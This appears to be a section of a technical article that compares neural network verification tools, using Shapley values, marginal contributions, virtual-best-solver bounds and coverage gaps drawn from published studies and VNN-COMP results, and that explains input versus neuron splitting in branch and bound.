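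Rahwan and Michalak (2013) proposed a different measure, the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine that the tools join the pool one at a time, and credit each tool with the tasks it adds on arrival. The Shapley value is a tool's average credit over all possible orders of arrival. For $n$ tools, with $E_{\pi,t}$ for the tools that arrive before $t$ in the order $\pi$,

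$$\varphi_t=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[u\big(E_{\pi,t}\cup\{t\}\big)-u\big(E_{\pi,t}\big)\Big].$$

Three tools can be added in six orders. C comes first in two of them and adds three tasks each time. In the other four, A or B has already solved task 1, so C adds only tasks 8 and 9. Its Shapley value is $(2\times 3+4\times 2)/6\approx 2.33$.

There is a quicker way when only the number of solved tasks matters. The credit for a task always goes to whichever of its solvers arrives first, and each solver is equally likely to do so. If $k_i$ tools solve task $i$, each of them therefore receives $1/k_i$ of a task on average:

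$$\varphi_t=\sum_{i\in R_t}\frac{1}{k_i}$$

A receives one third for task 1, a half for each of tasks 2 to 6, and all of task 7.

| Tool | Solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 3.83 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 2.83 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
| Sum | 16 | 3 | 9 |

The Shapley values add up to nine, the number of tasks in the union. In *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues list this as one of four properties that only the Shapley value has together. The other three are that a tool that never adds anything gets zero, interchangeable tools get equal values, and the values for two performance measures can be added. If C has a copy, both still get credit, 1.25 each.

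The same thing happened in the 2014 SAT competition, where the solvers Riss and Riss.1 each solved 172 of the 300 tasks in one track. Both had a marginal contribution of zero, but Fréchette and colleagues calculated a Shapley value of 6.92 for each and concluded that a portfolio should include at least one of them. VNN-COMP 2026 also had related tools, though not exact copies. Ladner and colleagues report that N2v is a Python successor to NNV from the same university, and that SuperSimple computes its bounds with a library from the α,β-CROWN project.

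A user can't rely on the Shapley value to decide which tool to add next. In the example, B has a higher value than C but adds nothing for a user who already has A, because B gets its credit from the orders in which it is added before A. For a user with a fixed set of tools, the relevant number is a new tool's marginal contribution to that set. The Shapley value is better for dividing credit among developers.

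*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) shows how far the measures can diverge on neural networks. The study ran five verifiers on CPUs and three on GPUs, all with default settings and an hour per task, to check whether image classifiers were locally robust. On 2,500 tasks with networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, the GPU verifier β-CROWN solved the most tasks, 2,247, and had the largest share of the Shapley values, 42%. But its share of the marginal contributions rounded to zero, because at least one of the other two GPU verifiers solved almost every task that β-CROWN did.

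König and colleagues report marginal contributions mainly as shares of their sum, which can make a small effect look large. MN-BaB's share on these tasks was 69%, but all three GPU tools together solved 2,308 tasks, only 61 more than β-CROWN alone. Among the five CPU tools, BaBSB solved the fewest tasks, 358 of 2,500, but had a larger share (22%) than VeriNet (16%), which solved 1,799.

### The virtual best solver

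Research on algorithm selection, which is about choosing the right program for each task, has long used a near relative of union coverage. Xu and colleagues distinguish the single best solver, the winner of a competition category, from the virtual best solver, an imaginary program that performs as well on every task as the best entrant did on that task. If tool $t$ needs time $\tau_t(i)$ for task $i$, the virtual best solver needs

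$$\tau_{\text{VBS}}(i)=\min_{t\in T}\tau_t(i).$$

Within a given time limit, the virtual best solver solves exactly the tasks in the union. Union coverage counts these tasks but not the time taken to solve them, so a tool that is always the fastest but solves nothing new makes the virtual best solver faster without changing union coverage. Fréchette and colleagues combine the number of solved tasks and speed in one score by adding a small speed bonus for each solved task, scaled so that all the bonuses together never count for more than one additional task.

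Nobody can run the virtual best solver on a new task, because choosing the best tool requires knowing how every tool will do. Xu and colleagues therefore treat it as an upper bound on what a program could achieve by choosing among the same solvers. On the hand-made tasks of the 2011 SAT competition, the best of 15 solvers solved 49.7%, their selection program SATzilla solved 66.0%, and an ideal choice among all 15 would have solved 73.7%.

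The bound also depends on which tools are included. With all 25 entrants in that category instead of 15, the ideal choice would have solved 76.3%. Adding a tool can raise a union but never lower it, so the union of the 13 tools ranked at VNN-COMP in 2026 would have an advantage over the union of the seven ranked in 2025 even if the methods had not improved.

### What a summary table can tell

Competition reports usually give two totals for each tool, the number of properties it verified and the number it falsified. These don't determine the union, but they do limit it. Write $V_t$ and $F_t$ for the two sets of tasks. If no task is credited both ways, the tasks that some tool verified and the tasks that some tool falsified don't overlap, and

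$$u(T)=\Big|\bigcup_t V_t\Big|+\Big|\bigcup_t F_t\Big|\;\ge\;\max_t|V_t|+\max_t|F_t| .$$

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the size of the union, and the number of tasks is an upper bound. In the invented example, A verified five properties and C falsified three, so the union must contain at least eight tasks, one more than A solved. It can contain at most ten, and it actually contains nine.

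On the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN verified the most properties (1,982) and also falsified the most (1,182). The union of all tools' results therefore covers at least α,β-CROWN's own total of 3,164 tasks and at most all 3,373, so the coverage gap could be from zero to 6.2 percentage points.

Applying the rule to each benchmark separately and adding the results can raise the lower bound, because different tools may lead on different benchmarks. On ViT, ACT is credited with 200 tasks and α,β-CROWN with 123. The difference of 77 raises the lower bound to 3,241 and makes the gap at least 2.3 points. But the entire increase comes from ACT's unrefuted claims, and the calculation is only as reliable as the credited answers.

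The condition that no task is credited both ways can also fail. Ladner and colleagues explain that under the 2026 rules, a counterexample earns full points even if it misses the output conditions by up to $10^{-4}$. Such a near miss doesn't refute another tool's "verified" result, so both tools can receive credit for the same task. Adding the largest verified count to the largest falsified count could then count that task twice. A single tool's total is always a lower bound on the union, because a tool gives only one answer per task. Both figures above use such totals.

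Calculating the union exactly requires every tool's result on every task, so the data has to come from the published result files. The steps are to match the files by network and property, remove the penalised answers, decide how to treat the near misses, and count the tasks that still have at least one credited answer.

### Why a cactus plot is not enough

Many papers on verifiers contain a cactus plot, which has one curve per tool. The tasks that the tool solved are sorted from fastest to slowest, and the curve plots the number solved against the time limit needed to solve that many. Readers can use the curve to find how many tasks the tool would solve under a shorter limit. *PEREGRINN* (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) uses such plots to compare versions of its verifier.

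But the sorting discards which tasks each tool solved. Suppose two tools each solve five of ten tasks, in one, two, three, four and five seconds. Their curves coincide whether or not they solved the same tasks. The union is five if they did, which makes the second tool redundant, and ten if they solved five different tasks each, which is twice the coverage of either tool. Curves that lie far apart don't show how much the solved tasks overlap either, as C's curve in the example would lie far below B's.

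König and colleagues also compare pairs of tools with scatter plots, in which each point is a task and its coordinates are the two tools' running times. Tasks that a tool failed to solve are plotted at its 3,600-second limit, which makes it easy to see the tasks that only one tool solved. VeriNet and nnenum have similar totals on the handwritten digits, 1,799 and 1,754, but their scatter plot shows that each solved tasks that the other did not. Comparing all 13 tools of VNN-COMP 2026 this way would take 78 plots, and the overlaps between pairs still wouldn't give the size of the full union.

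### What the union costs

A more serious objection is that the union gets more computing time. If each of $k$ tools may run for the full time limit on a task, the union uses up to $k$ times as much computation as the best single tool, so a coverage gap may partly measure the extra time. A parallel portfolio would stop all its tools as soon as one succeeds, so easy tasks would need little computation, but hard tasks would still use most of the larger budget. In the invented example, A might solve tasks 8 and 9 by itself if it had three times as long, in which case the gap would be no reason to install C.

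A fair comparison gives both sides the same total budget. Write $R_t(L)$ for the tasks that tool $t$ solves within a limit $L$. The union has a real advantage if

$$\Big|\bigcup_{t\in T}R_t(L/k)\Big|\;>\;\max_t|R_t(L)| ,$$

that is, if $k$ tools with a $k$-th of the time each still solve more than the best tool with all of it. One can also leave the tools in the union at the full limit and give the best single tool $k$ times as long.

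König and colleagues ran this test on two pairs of tools, giving each tool in a pair 1,800 seconds and the single tool 3,600. The table shows the results next to the union of all five processor-based tools, each given 3,600 seconds. There were 2,500 tasks per data set. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs.

| Data set | Best single tool, 3,600 s | Two tools, 1,800 s each | Five tools, 3,600 s each |
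|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,799 (VeriNet) | 1,817 (VeriNet and nnenum) | 1,913 |
| CIFAR-10 | 915 (Neurify) | 963 (Neurify and VeriNet) | 972 |

On CIFAR-10, the pair keeps 48 of the 57 additional tasks in no more time than Neurify alone. On MNIST, it keeps only 18 of 114. Some of that drop comes from the three missing tools rather than the shorter time limit, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to extra time. But it shows that two different tools can solve slightly more tasks than one on MNIST, and about 5% more on CIFAR-10, in the same total time.

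Comparing tools by running time is fair only if a second costs the same on every machine. When König and colleagues compared CPU tools with GPU tools, they used cloud prices to cut the GPU tools' time by a factor of 46.9, from an hour to about 77 seconds. They call the comparison illustrative because it rests on many assumptions. The machines in VNN-COMP cost roughly the same, so equal time would also mean roughly equal cost.

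The competition doesn't compare the union with a single tool given the same total time. For the union of all 13 tools, a fair comparison would give α,β-CROWN 260 seconds per safeNLP task instead of 20. Results on a benchmark of robustly trained image classifiers suggest how much extra time might help. Before the competition, the benchmark's proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each candidate task, then chose 60 tasks, of which it had solved 42. In the competition, the average limit was 360 seconds and the top-scoring tool solved 38. The settings differed and the machines may have too, but nearly three times as much time seems to have added only about four solved tasks. That would fit branch and bound, where doubling the time may allow just one more round of splitting.

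## How far apart are the best tool and the union in published results?

On a single data set, the best tool in a pool is usually one to seven percentage points below the union. The gap can be much wider when no tool in the pool is consistently strong, and in one set of results the union covered almost twice as many tasks as the best tool. When one tool leads on nearly everything, as in the 2026 competition, the others may add very little.

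### Eight verifiers on 79 networks

König and colleagues collected 41 networks trained on MNIST and 38 trained on CIFAR-10 from public repositories and tested each network's local robustness on 100 images. Their main results use $\epsilon=0.012$, about three brightness steps out of 255, and they repeated the runs with eight other values between 0.004 and 0.04. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

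The study included only complete verifiers that finished in the top five at VNN-COMP in 2021 or 2022, or that worked with DNNV, a framework that translates a network and a property into each tool's input format. BaBSB, Marabou, Neurify, nnenum and VeriNet each ran on a single CPU core with 3 GB of memory, while BaDNB, β-CROWN and MN-BaB ran on a GPU.

Most of the networks use only ReLU activations, which gives 2,500 tasks per data set at each value of $\epsilon$. The last column of the table covers all nine values, or 22,500 tasks. The union's size in that column is the sum of the tools' Shapley values. The percentages are calculated from the study's figures.

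| Pool | Best single tool | Union | Gap | Gap over all nine values of $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 CPU tools, MNIST | VeriNet, 1,799 (72.0%) | 1,913 (76.5%) | 4.6 points | 6.8 points |
| 5 CPU tools, CIFAR-10 | Neurify, 915 (36.6%) | 972 (38.9%) | 2.3 points | 2.9 points |
| 3 GPU tools, MNIST | β-CROWN, 2,247 (89.9%) | 2,308 (92.3%) | 2.4 points | 3.6 points |
| 3 GPU tools, CIFAR-10 | BaDNB, 2,332 (93.3%) | 2,364 (94.6%) | 1.3 points | 1.4 points |

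A gap of one or two points is small partly because the best tool left few tasks for the others to solve. BaDNB failed on 168 CIFAR-10 tasks, and another GPU tool solved 32 of them, or 19%. On MNIST, the other GPU tools solved 24% of the tasks that β-CROWN left unsolved. Among the CPU tools on CIFAR-10, by contrast, Neurify left 1,585 tasks unsolved, and the other four together solved 57 of them, or 4%. Each of these five tools failed with errors on at least 1,400 of the CIFAR-10 tasks, mostly because of the network's structure, so adding more tools of the same kind couldn't help much.

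The next table gives each tool's marginal contribution and Shapley value in tasks, within its own group of CPU or GPU tools.

| Tool | MNIST: solved | Marginal | Shapley | CIFAR-10: solved | Marginal | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB (CPU) | 358 | 23 | 118 | 307 | 0 | 86 |
| Marabou (CPU) | 1,001 | 20 | 312 | 400 | 0 | 117 |
| Neurify (CPU) | 871 | 26 | 265 | 915 | 119 | 411 |
| nnenum (CPU) | 1,754 | 18 | 600 | 76 | 8 | 28 |
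| VeriNet (CPU) | 1,799 | 16 | 618 | 841 | 31 | 330 |
| BaDNB (GPU) | 1,188 | 8 | 440 | 2,332 | 250 | 1,066 |
| β-CROWN (GPU) | 2,247 | 0 | 966 | 1,828 | 7 | 693 |
| MN-BaB (GPU) | 2,103 | 18 | 903 | 1,639 | 20 | 604 |

On MNIST, each of the five CPU tools solved some tasks that the other four could not, but dropping any one of them would lose at most 26 of 1,913 tasks. On CIFAR-10, one tool in each group matters far more than the rest. Dropping BaDNB would shrink the GPU union by 250 tasks, more than ten times the loss from dropping either of the other two GPU tools.

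The study's main finding is that no single verifier was best on all tasks, and each of the four pools had a different winner. Nnenum was a close second among the CPU tools on MNIST but last on CIFAR-10, where it solved 76 of 2,500 tasks. König and colleagues also conclude that any two verifiers outperform each other on distinct sets of tasks. That may be true of running times, but it is too strong for solved tasks. On MNIST networks with max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each patch of an image, β-CROWN solved 128 of 400 tasks. The GPU union was also 128, so no other GPU tool solved a task that β-CROWN missed.

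### Larger perturbations, other activations and proofs alone

The size of the perturbation can change which tools are useful. On MNIST at $\epsilon=0.012$, Marabou had a marginal contribution of 20 tasks. Over all nine values of $\epsilon$, its marginal contribution was 784 tasks, the highest of the CPU tools, although it solved 6,343 fewer tasks than VeriNet. Most of the other tools solved far more tasks than Marabou when $\epsilon$ was small, but Marabou caught up with or overtook them as $\epsilon$ grew. Tests on MNIST with only small perturbations would therefore have given little reason to keep Marabou. On CIFAR-10, the tools' shares of the marginal contributions hardly depended on $\epsilon$.

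The memory limit did not cause the differences either. Most of nnenum's failures on MNIST came from running out of memory, so König and colleagues gave it 30 GB instead of 3. It solved few additional tasks, and timeouts largely replaced the memory errors.

The choice of tool mattered much more for networks that use tanh or sigmoid, which are smooth alternatives to ReLU. In König and colleagues' equal-cost comparison of CPU and GPU tools, VeriNet solved 556 of the 600 MNIST tasks with tanh networks and β-CROWN solved 319, while MN-BaB returned only errors. VeriNet's share of the marginal contributions was 91% and β-CROWN's was 9%. Since VeriNet solved 237 more tasks, those shares correspond to roughly 263 tasks that only VeriNet solved and 26 that only β-CROWN solved. The union would therefore be about 582 tasks, about four percentage points more than VeriNet alone. On CIFAR-10, VeriNet solved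 none of the tanh tasks, so the union was β-CROWN's total.

Counting counterexamples along with proofs can also obscure differences between tools. Of the 2,364 CIFAR-10 tasks that the GPU tools solved together, 2,262 had counterexamples and only 102 were proofs. When König and colleagues counted only proofs, again at equal cost, BaDNB verified 86 properties and β-CROWN 61. β-CROWN's share of the marginal contributions was 35%, and MN-BaB's was zero. In the equal-cost count that included counterexamples, β-CROWN's share was 27% and MN-BaB's was 28%. β-CROWN is clearly the most useful second tool on these networks for a user who needs proofs, but the overall counts would make MN-BaB look just as good.

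### One tool for both data sets

The gaps so far apply to a user who can pick a different tool for each data set. Someone who must use one GPU tool for both would do best with β-CROWN, which solved $2247+1828=4075$ of 5,000 tasks, or 81.5%. The union covers $2308+2364=4672$, or 93.4%, so the gap is 11.9 points, several times the gap on either data set alone.

Most of this larger gap disappears if the user runs β-CROWN on MNIST and BaDNB on CIFAR-10. That combination solves 4,579 tasks, 93 fewer than the union. BaDNB did badly on MNIST largely because it couldn't handle many of the networks there, so a gap calculated over a broad collection of tasks can mostly reflect which networks each tool supports. This effect is smaller for the CPU tools. VeriNet solved 2,640 tasks across both data sets, compared with 2,885 for the union, a gap of 4.9 percentage points.

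### The 2022 competition, task by task

König and colleagues also analysed the result files of VNN-COMP 2022. They left out CGDTest, the only incomplete verifier, which had returned many wrong answers. They sorted the tasks into three categories: fully connected networks, convolutional and residual networks (both common for images), and a group they call "complex". In the table, the unions of the CPU tools are sums of Shapley values, so rounding may put them off by a task or two. The last column is β-CROWN's total plus the tasks that exactly one other tool solved, so it is a lower bound.

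| Category | Best CPU tool | Union of CPU tools | β-CROWN (GPU) | Union of all tools, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | nnenum, 411 | 434 | 448 | 448 |
| Convolutional and residual | Marabou, 122 | 239 | 312 | 350 |
| Complex | PeregriNN, 24 | 24 | 191 | 192 |

On convolutional and residual networks, the union of the CPU tools solved nearly twice as many tasks as the best single CPU tool. Marabou solved 91 tasks that no other CPU tool could, VeraPak 42 and nnenum 17. However, β-CROWN alone solved 73 more tasks than all the CPU tools together. A wide gap between the best tool and the union means that the tools in a pool have different strengths, but the pool as a whole may still be weak.

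Adding β-CROWN narrowed the gap in this category, but Marabou was still the only tool to solve 36 of the tasks and VeraPak the only one to solve another two, so the union was at least 12% larger than β-CROWN's total. In the other two categories, the other tools added almost nothing to what β-CROWN solved. Over all three categories, β-CROWN solved 951 tasks and the union at least 990.

The three GPU tools of 2022 barely complemented each other. MN-BaB solved no task that both of the other GPU tools had missed, and neither did VeriNet, which ran on a GPU in the competition. König and colleagues contrast this with their own experiments, in which the GPU tools did complement each other. They also published Shapley values for the joint pool of CPU and GPU tools, but these can't be right. A tool's Shapley value for solved tasks can never be smaller than its marginal contribution, yet in the convolutional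 and residual category β-CROWN has a Shapley value of 6 and a marginal contribution of 15. The lower bounds in the table don't depend on the Shapley values.

### The 2026 competition

At VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks on the regular track, so the other twelve tools could add at most 209. The totals in this section are calculated from the tables that Ladner and colleagues published. They exclude the properties that SobolBox claims to have verified by sampling, and ACT's unconfirmed answers on the vision-transformer benchmark ViT are counted separately.

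On 13 of the 24 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN solved every task, so the gap there is exactly zero. These benchmarks include safeNLP and ACAS Xu and make up 2,166 tasks, nearly two thirds of the track. All 209 unsolved tasks are in the other 11 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | α,β-CROWN | Most by another tool | Union, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (without ACT) | 200 | 123 | 111 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 160 |
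| CORA | 180 | 152 | 152 | 152 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 177 | 178 | 178 |
| Robustly trained classifiers | 60 | 38 | 33 | 39 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 36 | 22 | 36 |
| YOLO (object detection) | 72 | 66 | 64 | 66 |
| cGAN | 21 | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| Metaroom | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 68 | 66 | 68 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 59 | 53 | 59 |
| Sum | 1,207 | 998 | – | 1,001 |

The benchmark totals alone show that the union contains at least 3,165 tasks, one more than α,β-CROWN solved, because Vibecheck solved 178 tasks on Tiny ImageNet and α,β-CROWN solved 177. A user who picked the best tool for each benchmark in hindsight would also solve 3,165. In König and colleagues' experiments, the same hindsight would have let a user of β-CROWN solve 504 more tasks.

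Ladner and colleagues also list every tool's running time on each task, and these times add two more tasks to the union. One is from cGAN, where α,β-CROWN verified eight of the nine properties that any tool verified. At least two tools have running times for each of the nine, so the union includes all nine even without SobolBox. The other task is from the robustly trained classifiers. Only Vibecheck solved it, by finding a counterexample in 4.2 seconds.

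The running times also narrow down the union on the robustly trained classifiers, one of the hardest benchmarks, which has 60 tasks. At least one tool solved 31 of the first 50. α,β-CROWN missed one of those 31 but solved 38 tasks in total, so it must have solved at least eight of the last ten. The union of all tools therefore covers between 39 and 41 tasks, which means the other tools solved between one and three of the 22 that α,β-CROWN left unsolved.

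With the two extra tasks, the union for the whole track is at least 3,167 tasks (93.9%), three more than α,β-CROWN alone. ACT's answers on ViT, if right, add another 77, bringing the total to 3,244 (96.2%). SoundnessBench may add one more. If α,β-CROWN's wrong answer there was to report a false property as verified, another tool must have supplied the counterexample, and the union would cover all 60 of that benchmark's tasks.

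These are all lower bounds, and the true gap could be as large as 6.2 points. Matching totals give some reason to expect a smaller gap. On CORA, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both verified 25 properties and falsified 127, and on Metaroom, three tools each verified 93 and falsified 6. The simplest explanation is that the tools in each group solved the same tasks, though equal totals don't prove it.

On the extended track, the gap between the best tool and the union is certainly zero, because α,β-CROWN solved all 245 tasks.

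α,β-CROWN's marginal contribution, the number of solved tasks the union would lose without it, is at least 15. Only three tools solved any of the traffic-sign tasks. α,β-CROWN solved 36, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one, so at least 13 of α,β-CROWN's were solved by no other tool. On the robustly trained classifiers, α,β-CROWN also verified two properties that no other tool settled, one after 481 seconds and the other after 298.

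### What happens without the strongest tool

A small gap may simply mean that the pool contains one very good tool. The study by König and colleagues makes it possible to test this exactly. Suppose the best tool $a$ solves $|R_a|$ tasks and the runner-up $b$ solves $|R_b|$. Removing $a$ takes its marginal contribution away from the union and makes $b$ the new best tool. In tasks, the gap changes by

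$$\big(|R_a|-|R_b|\big)-\mathrm{MC}_a .$$

Removing the best tool widens the gap between the union and the best remaining tool if the removed tool's lead over the runner-up is larger than its marginal contribution. On CIFAR-10, BaDNB led β-CROWN by 504 tasks and had a marginal contribution of 250. Without BaDNB, the GPU union falls to 2,114 tasks, the best remaining tool, β-CROWN, solves 1,828, and the gap grows from 1.3 to 11.4 percentage points. On MNIST, removing β-CROWN leaves the union unchanged, but MN-BaB becomes the best tool and the gap grows from 2.4 to 8.2 points.

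Removing the best tool can also shrink the gap. Without Neurify, the CPU union on CIFAR-10 falls by 119 tasks, to 853. The best single result falls by only 74, to VeriNet's 841, so the gap shrinks from 2.3 percentage points to 0.5.

For the 2026 competition, only bounds on the gap are possible. Without α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the best tool on the regular track is PyRAT, which solved 2,679 tasks (79.4%). Adding up the highest total on each benchmark among the remaining eleven tools gives a union of at least 2,791 tasks, 112 more than PyRAT solved, so the gap is at least 3.3 percentage points. The largest differences are on Tiny ImageNet, where Bright solved 30 more tasks than PyRAT, and on CIFAR-100, where NeuralSAT solved 18 more.

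Adding the highest number of verified properties on each benchmark to the highest number of counterexamples, even if they come from different tools, gives a total of 2,814 and a gap of 4.0 points. That total is less reliable because it can count a task twice. It does so on the extended track's adaptive cruise control benchmark, where α,β-CROWN verified 34 properties and Vibecheck found 17 counterexamples, which makes 51 answers for 50 tasks.

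The union of the remaining tools can contain at most 3,261 tasks. On the control benchmark LSNC, 68 properties were verified by both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck but by no other tool. On the traffic signs, the other eleven tools solved one task between them. The gap is therefore between 3.3 and 17.3 points.

This range overlaps with the one for the full pool, which runs from 0.1 to 6.2 points if ACT's ViT answers don't count, so the totals for the whole track can't establish that the gap widened. It did widen on the 13 benchmarks that α,β-CROWN solved completely. With all tools in the pool, the gap on these 2,166 tasks is zero. Without the top two, PyRAT solves 1,985 of them and the union covers at least 2,015, so the gap is at least 30 tasks. Of those 30, 14 come from ReLUSplitter, where PyRAT solved 94 tasks and NeuralSAT and ACT each solved 108, and 11 come from the encoded logic formulas.

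### Why the study and the competition give different pictures

In the controlled study, the best GPU tool changed with the data set. At VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN solved the most tasks, or tied for the most, on 22 of the 24 benchmarks. On Tiny ImageNet it solved one task fewer than the best tool, and on ViT it solved fewer than ACT.

König and colleagues thought the size and diversity of their task collection most likely explained why their results differed from those of the 2022 competition. They used 79 networks for local robustness, while the competition used 17. A larger and more varied set is more likely to include networks that each tool handles badly. But the 2026 competition was also varied, with benchmarks on power grids, language, object detection and vision transformers, and one tool still led on almost all of them. Diversity alone doesn't seem to produce a wide gap if a tool's developers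 have prepared it for every benchmark.

Tuning is therefore a strong candidate explanation. The study ran all tools with default settings, and many failures had little to do with how hard a property was to prove. Neurify, for example, needs images with two or four dimensions and failed on many MNIST networks that expect three. Competition teams can fix such problems before the final run. α,β-CROWN's team keeps a separate version of the tool for reproducing its competition results and asks users to use the main version for everything else. The study's results were also distorted because DNNV included an older version of VeriNet than the one VeriNet's developers offered separately. The study therefore probably makes some tools look weaker than they are when set up well.

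The tools have also changed. β-CROWN was one of eight separate verifiers in the study. By 2026, it was one component of α,β-CROWN, which also used cutting planes (extra constraints that tighten the bounds), branching for activation functions other than ReLU, and mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. Vibecheck combines a similar mix of methods. Each leading tool now includes some of the variety that used to be spread across separate tools, which would leave less for a union to add.

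The mix of tasks also affects the gap as a percentage, because easy tasks add to the total without adding to the gap. SafeNLP makes up 32% of the 2026 regular track, and its gap is zero. The 209 tasks separating α,β-CROWN from the union are 6.2% of the whole track, 9.1% of the track without SafeNLP, and 17.3% of the 11 benchmarks that have any gap. None of these percentages is more correct than the others, but a gap in percentage points means little without knowing how many easy tasks are in the total. König and colleagues also included easy tasks, mainly CIFAR-10 images with counterexamples.

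Time limits look like the weakest of the explanations. The study's one-hour limit was far longer than most in the competition. But in the equal-cost comparison, which gave the GPU tools about 77 seconds, β-CROWN's total on the MNIST networks with ReLU fell only from 2,247 to 2,245, and MN-BaB's from 2,103 to 2,083. The largest loss on any ReLU task was BaDNB's on CIFAR-10, from 2,332 to 2,217, or about 5%.

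All these conditions changed together, so we can't tell from the published results how much each one matters. A direct test would be to run the 2026 tools on the study's 79 networks, first with default settings and then after their developers had tuned them. If α,β-CROWN led on both data sets even without tuning, better tools would be the main explanation for the narrow gap at the competition. If the best tool again changed from one data set to the other and tuning removed the difference, the developers' preparation would explain the narrow gap more than the methods would.

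## Why do different tools solve different tasks?

Even without such a test, results on individual VNN-COMP 2026 benchmarks separate some of the causes. On CIFAR-100, a set of 200 robustness tasks for image classifiers, NNV verified 93 properties and found 12 counterexamples. Its successor N2v verified none and found 32 counterexamples. If no task was credited as verified for one tool and as having a counterexample for the other, the two tools together solved at least 125 tasks, 20 more than NNV alone.

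NNV and N2v search for counterexamples differently, which probably explains much of this reversal. Other reversals come from how a tool splits a task, from software that cannot process a network, or from settings. The competition never varies these factors one at a time, so most of the explanations here are best inferences from the totals rather than experimental results.

### SuperSimple, a baseline without splitting

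SuperSimple is useful for telling the causes apart because its author, Konstantin Kaulen, deliberately left out most of what the leading tools have. It first runs projected gradient descent to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes linear bounds with CROWN, which picks the slope of each line by a fixed rule. If these bounds are too loose, it uses α-CROWN, which improves the slopes by gradient ascent. If they are still too loose, it stops without splitting the task.

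Kaulen's description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, gives several purposes for such a tool. It measures how far a non-expert could get with simple methods and modest hardware. It may also reveal benchmarks on which elaborate tools waste time or are poorly configured. If it solves nearly all of a benchmark, that benchmark is too easy to be useful for comparing modern tools.

SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but verified only 544 properties, 27% as many. Both tools use the same library for bound propagation, so the difference in proofs comes mostly from what α,β-CROWN adds to that library, above all splitting, and from its use of a GPU, which SuperSimple ran without.

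Malbeware, a malware classification benchmark, comes close to Kaulen's idea of a solved benchmark, since SuperSimple solved 149 of its 150 tasks. But a typical proof took SuperSimple about 20 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took less than half a second. The simple approach can be faster at finding counterexamples. On the CORA benchmark, SuperSimple usually found them in about 0.2 seconds, compared with just under 0.3 for α,β-CROWN and 1.1 for Vibecheck.

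### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

Branch and bound can cut the input box or fix the states of neurons. Which works better depends largely on how many inputs can vary and how widely.

The two-neuron network from the start shows how input splitting works. The property was $x_5\le 0$ for $-1\le x_1\le 1$ and $-2\le x_2\le 2$, and plain intervals gave only $x_5\le 1$. Cut the box at $x_2=0$. In the lower half, the sum inside $x_4$ is at most 0, so $x_4=0$ and $x_5\le -1$. In the upper half, intervals give $x_3\ge 0.5$ and $x_4\le 2$, hence $x_5\le 0.5$, which is not enough. Cut this half again at $x_2=1$:

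$$0\le x_2\le 1:\quad x_5\le -0.5+1-1=-0.5,\qquad\qquad 1\le x_2\le 2:\quad x_5\le -1+2-1=0.$$

Three boxes prove the property without anything better than intervals, because the error of the intervals shrinks with the box.

The drawback is that cutting each of $n$ inputs into $m$ parts produces $m^n$ boxes. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so cutting each into ten parts produces 100,000 boxes, which a GPU can process in large batches. For a colour image with 3,072 input values, cutting every input once would produce $2^{3072}$ boxes, or about $10^{925}$. In practice, verifiers cut only the boxes they have not settled yet, along the inputs that matter most. But when thousands of pixels each contribute a little to the error, cutting the range of one pixel hardly improves the bounds.

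With neuron splitting, the number of cases grows with the number of open neurons instead. With $k$ open neurons, there are at most $2^k$ combinations of states, so 20 open neurons allow at most about a million, whether the network has five inputs or 3,072. If every pixel may change by only one brightness step, many neurons never change state, leaving fewer open. An ACAS Xu property, by contrast, can cover wide ranges of distance and speed, which tends to leave many neurons open.

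Not all of these combinations can occur. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches state along a flat boundary in the input space, and $k$ such boundaries cut an $n$-dimensional space into at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{k}{i}$$

regions. For two inputs and ten neurons, this is $1+10+45=56$ regions, far fewer than the $2^{10}=1024$ combinations on paper.

Neuron splitting is also certain to finish, because a linear program can decide any case in which every neuron has a fixed state. Input splitting has no such end point. Suppose the property for the small network were $x_5\le -0.5$. It is true, since the maximum of $x_5$ is exactly −0.5, at $x_1=1$, $x_2=2$. In a box around that corner whose side in the $x_2$ direction has length $d$, intervals give

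$$x_5\le -0.5+\tfrac{d}{2},$$

so the bound never quite reaches −0.5, however small the box. The earlier split on $x_4$ proves this property at once.

Several tools therefore use both methods. PyRAT splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks, and CORA splits both at the same time. In 2026, Agate proved properties only by combining plain intervals with input splitting, whereas SuperSimple used better bounds and no splitting. The table shows how many properties Agate and SuperSimple each verified on five benchmarks that both entered.

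| Benchmark | Inputs | Verified by α,β-CROWN | Agate | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench | 2 | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 85 | 54 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 418 | 162 | 161 |
| Distribution shift | 792 | 64 | 0 | 53 |
| Malbeware | about 4,000 | 121 | 0 | 120 |

Agate does better on the benchmarks with few inputs, the tools tie at 30 inputs, and Agate verifies nothing on the two benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of inputs. The bug that invalidated Agate's counterexamples did not affect these numbers, which count only proofs. But Agate was an early implementation and had a GPU, so the number of inputs may not explain all of these differences.

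LinearizeNN doesn't fit the pattern. It has only four inputs, yet Agate verified none of its 59 true properties and SuperSimple verified 14. A likely reason is that these properties compare the network's output with a linear function of its inputs. Intervals discard the connection between output and inputs, so Agate would need very small boxes to recover it.

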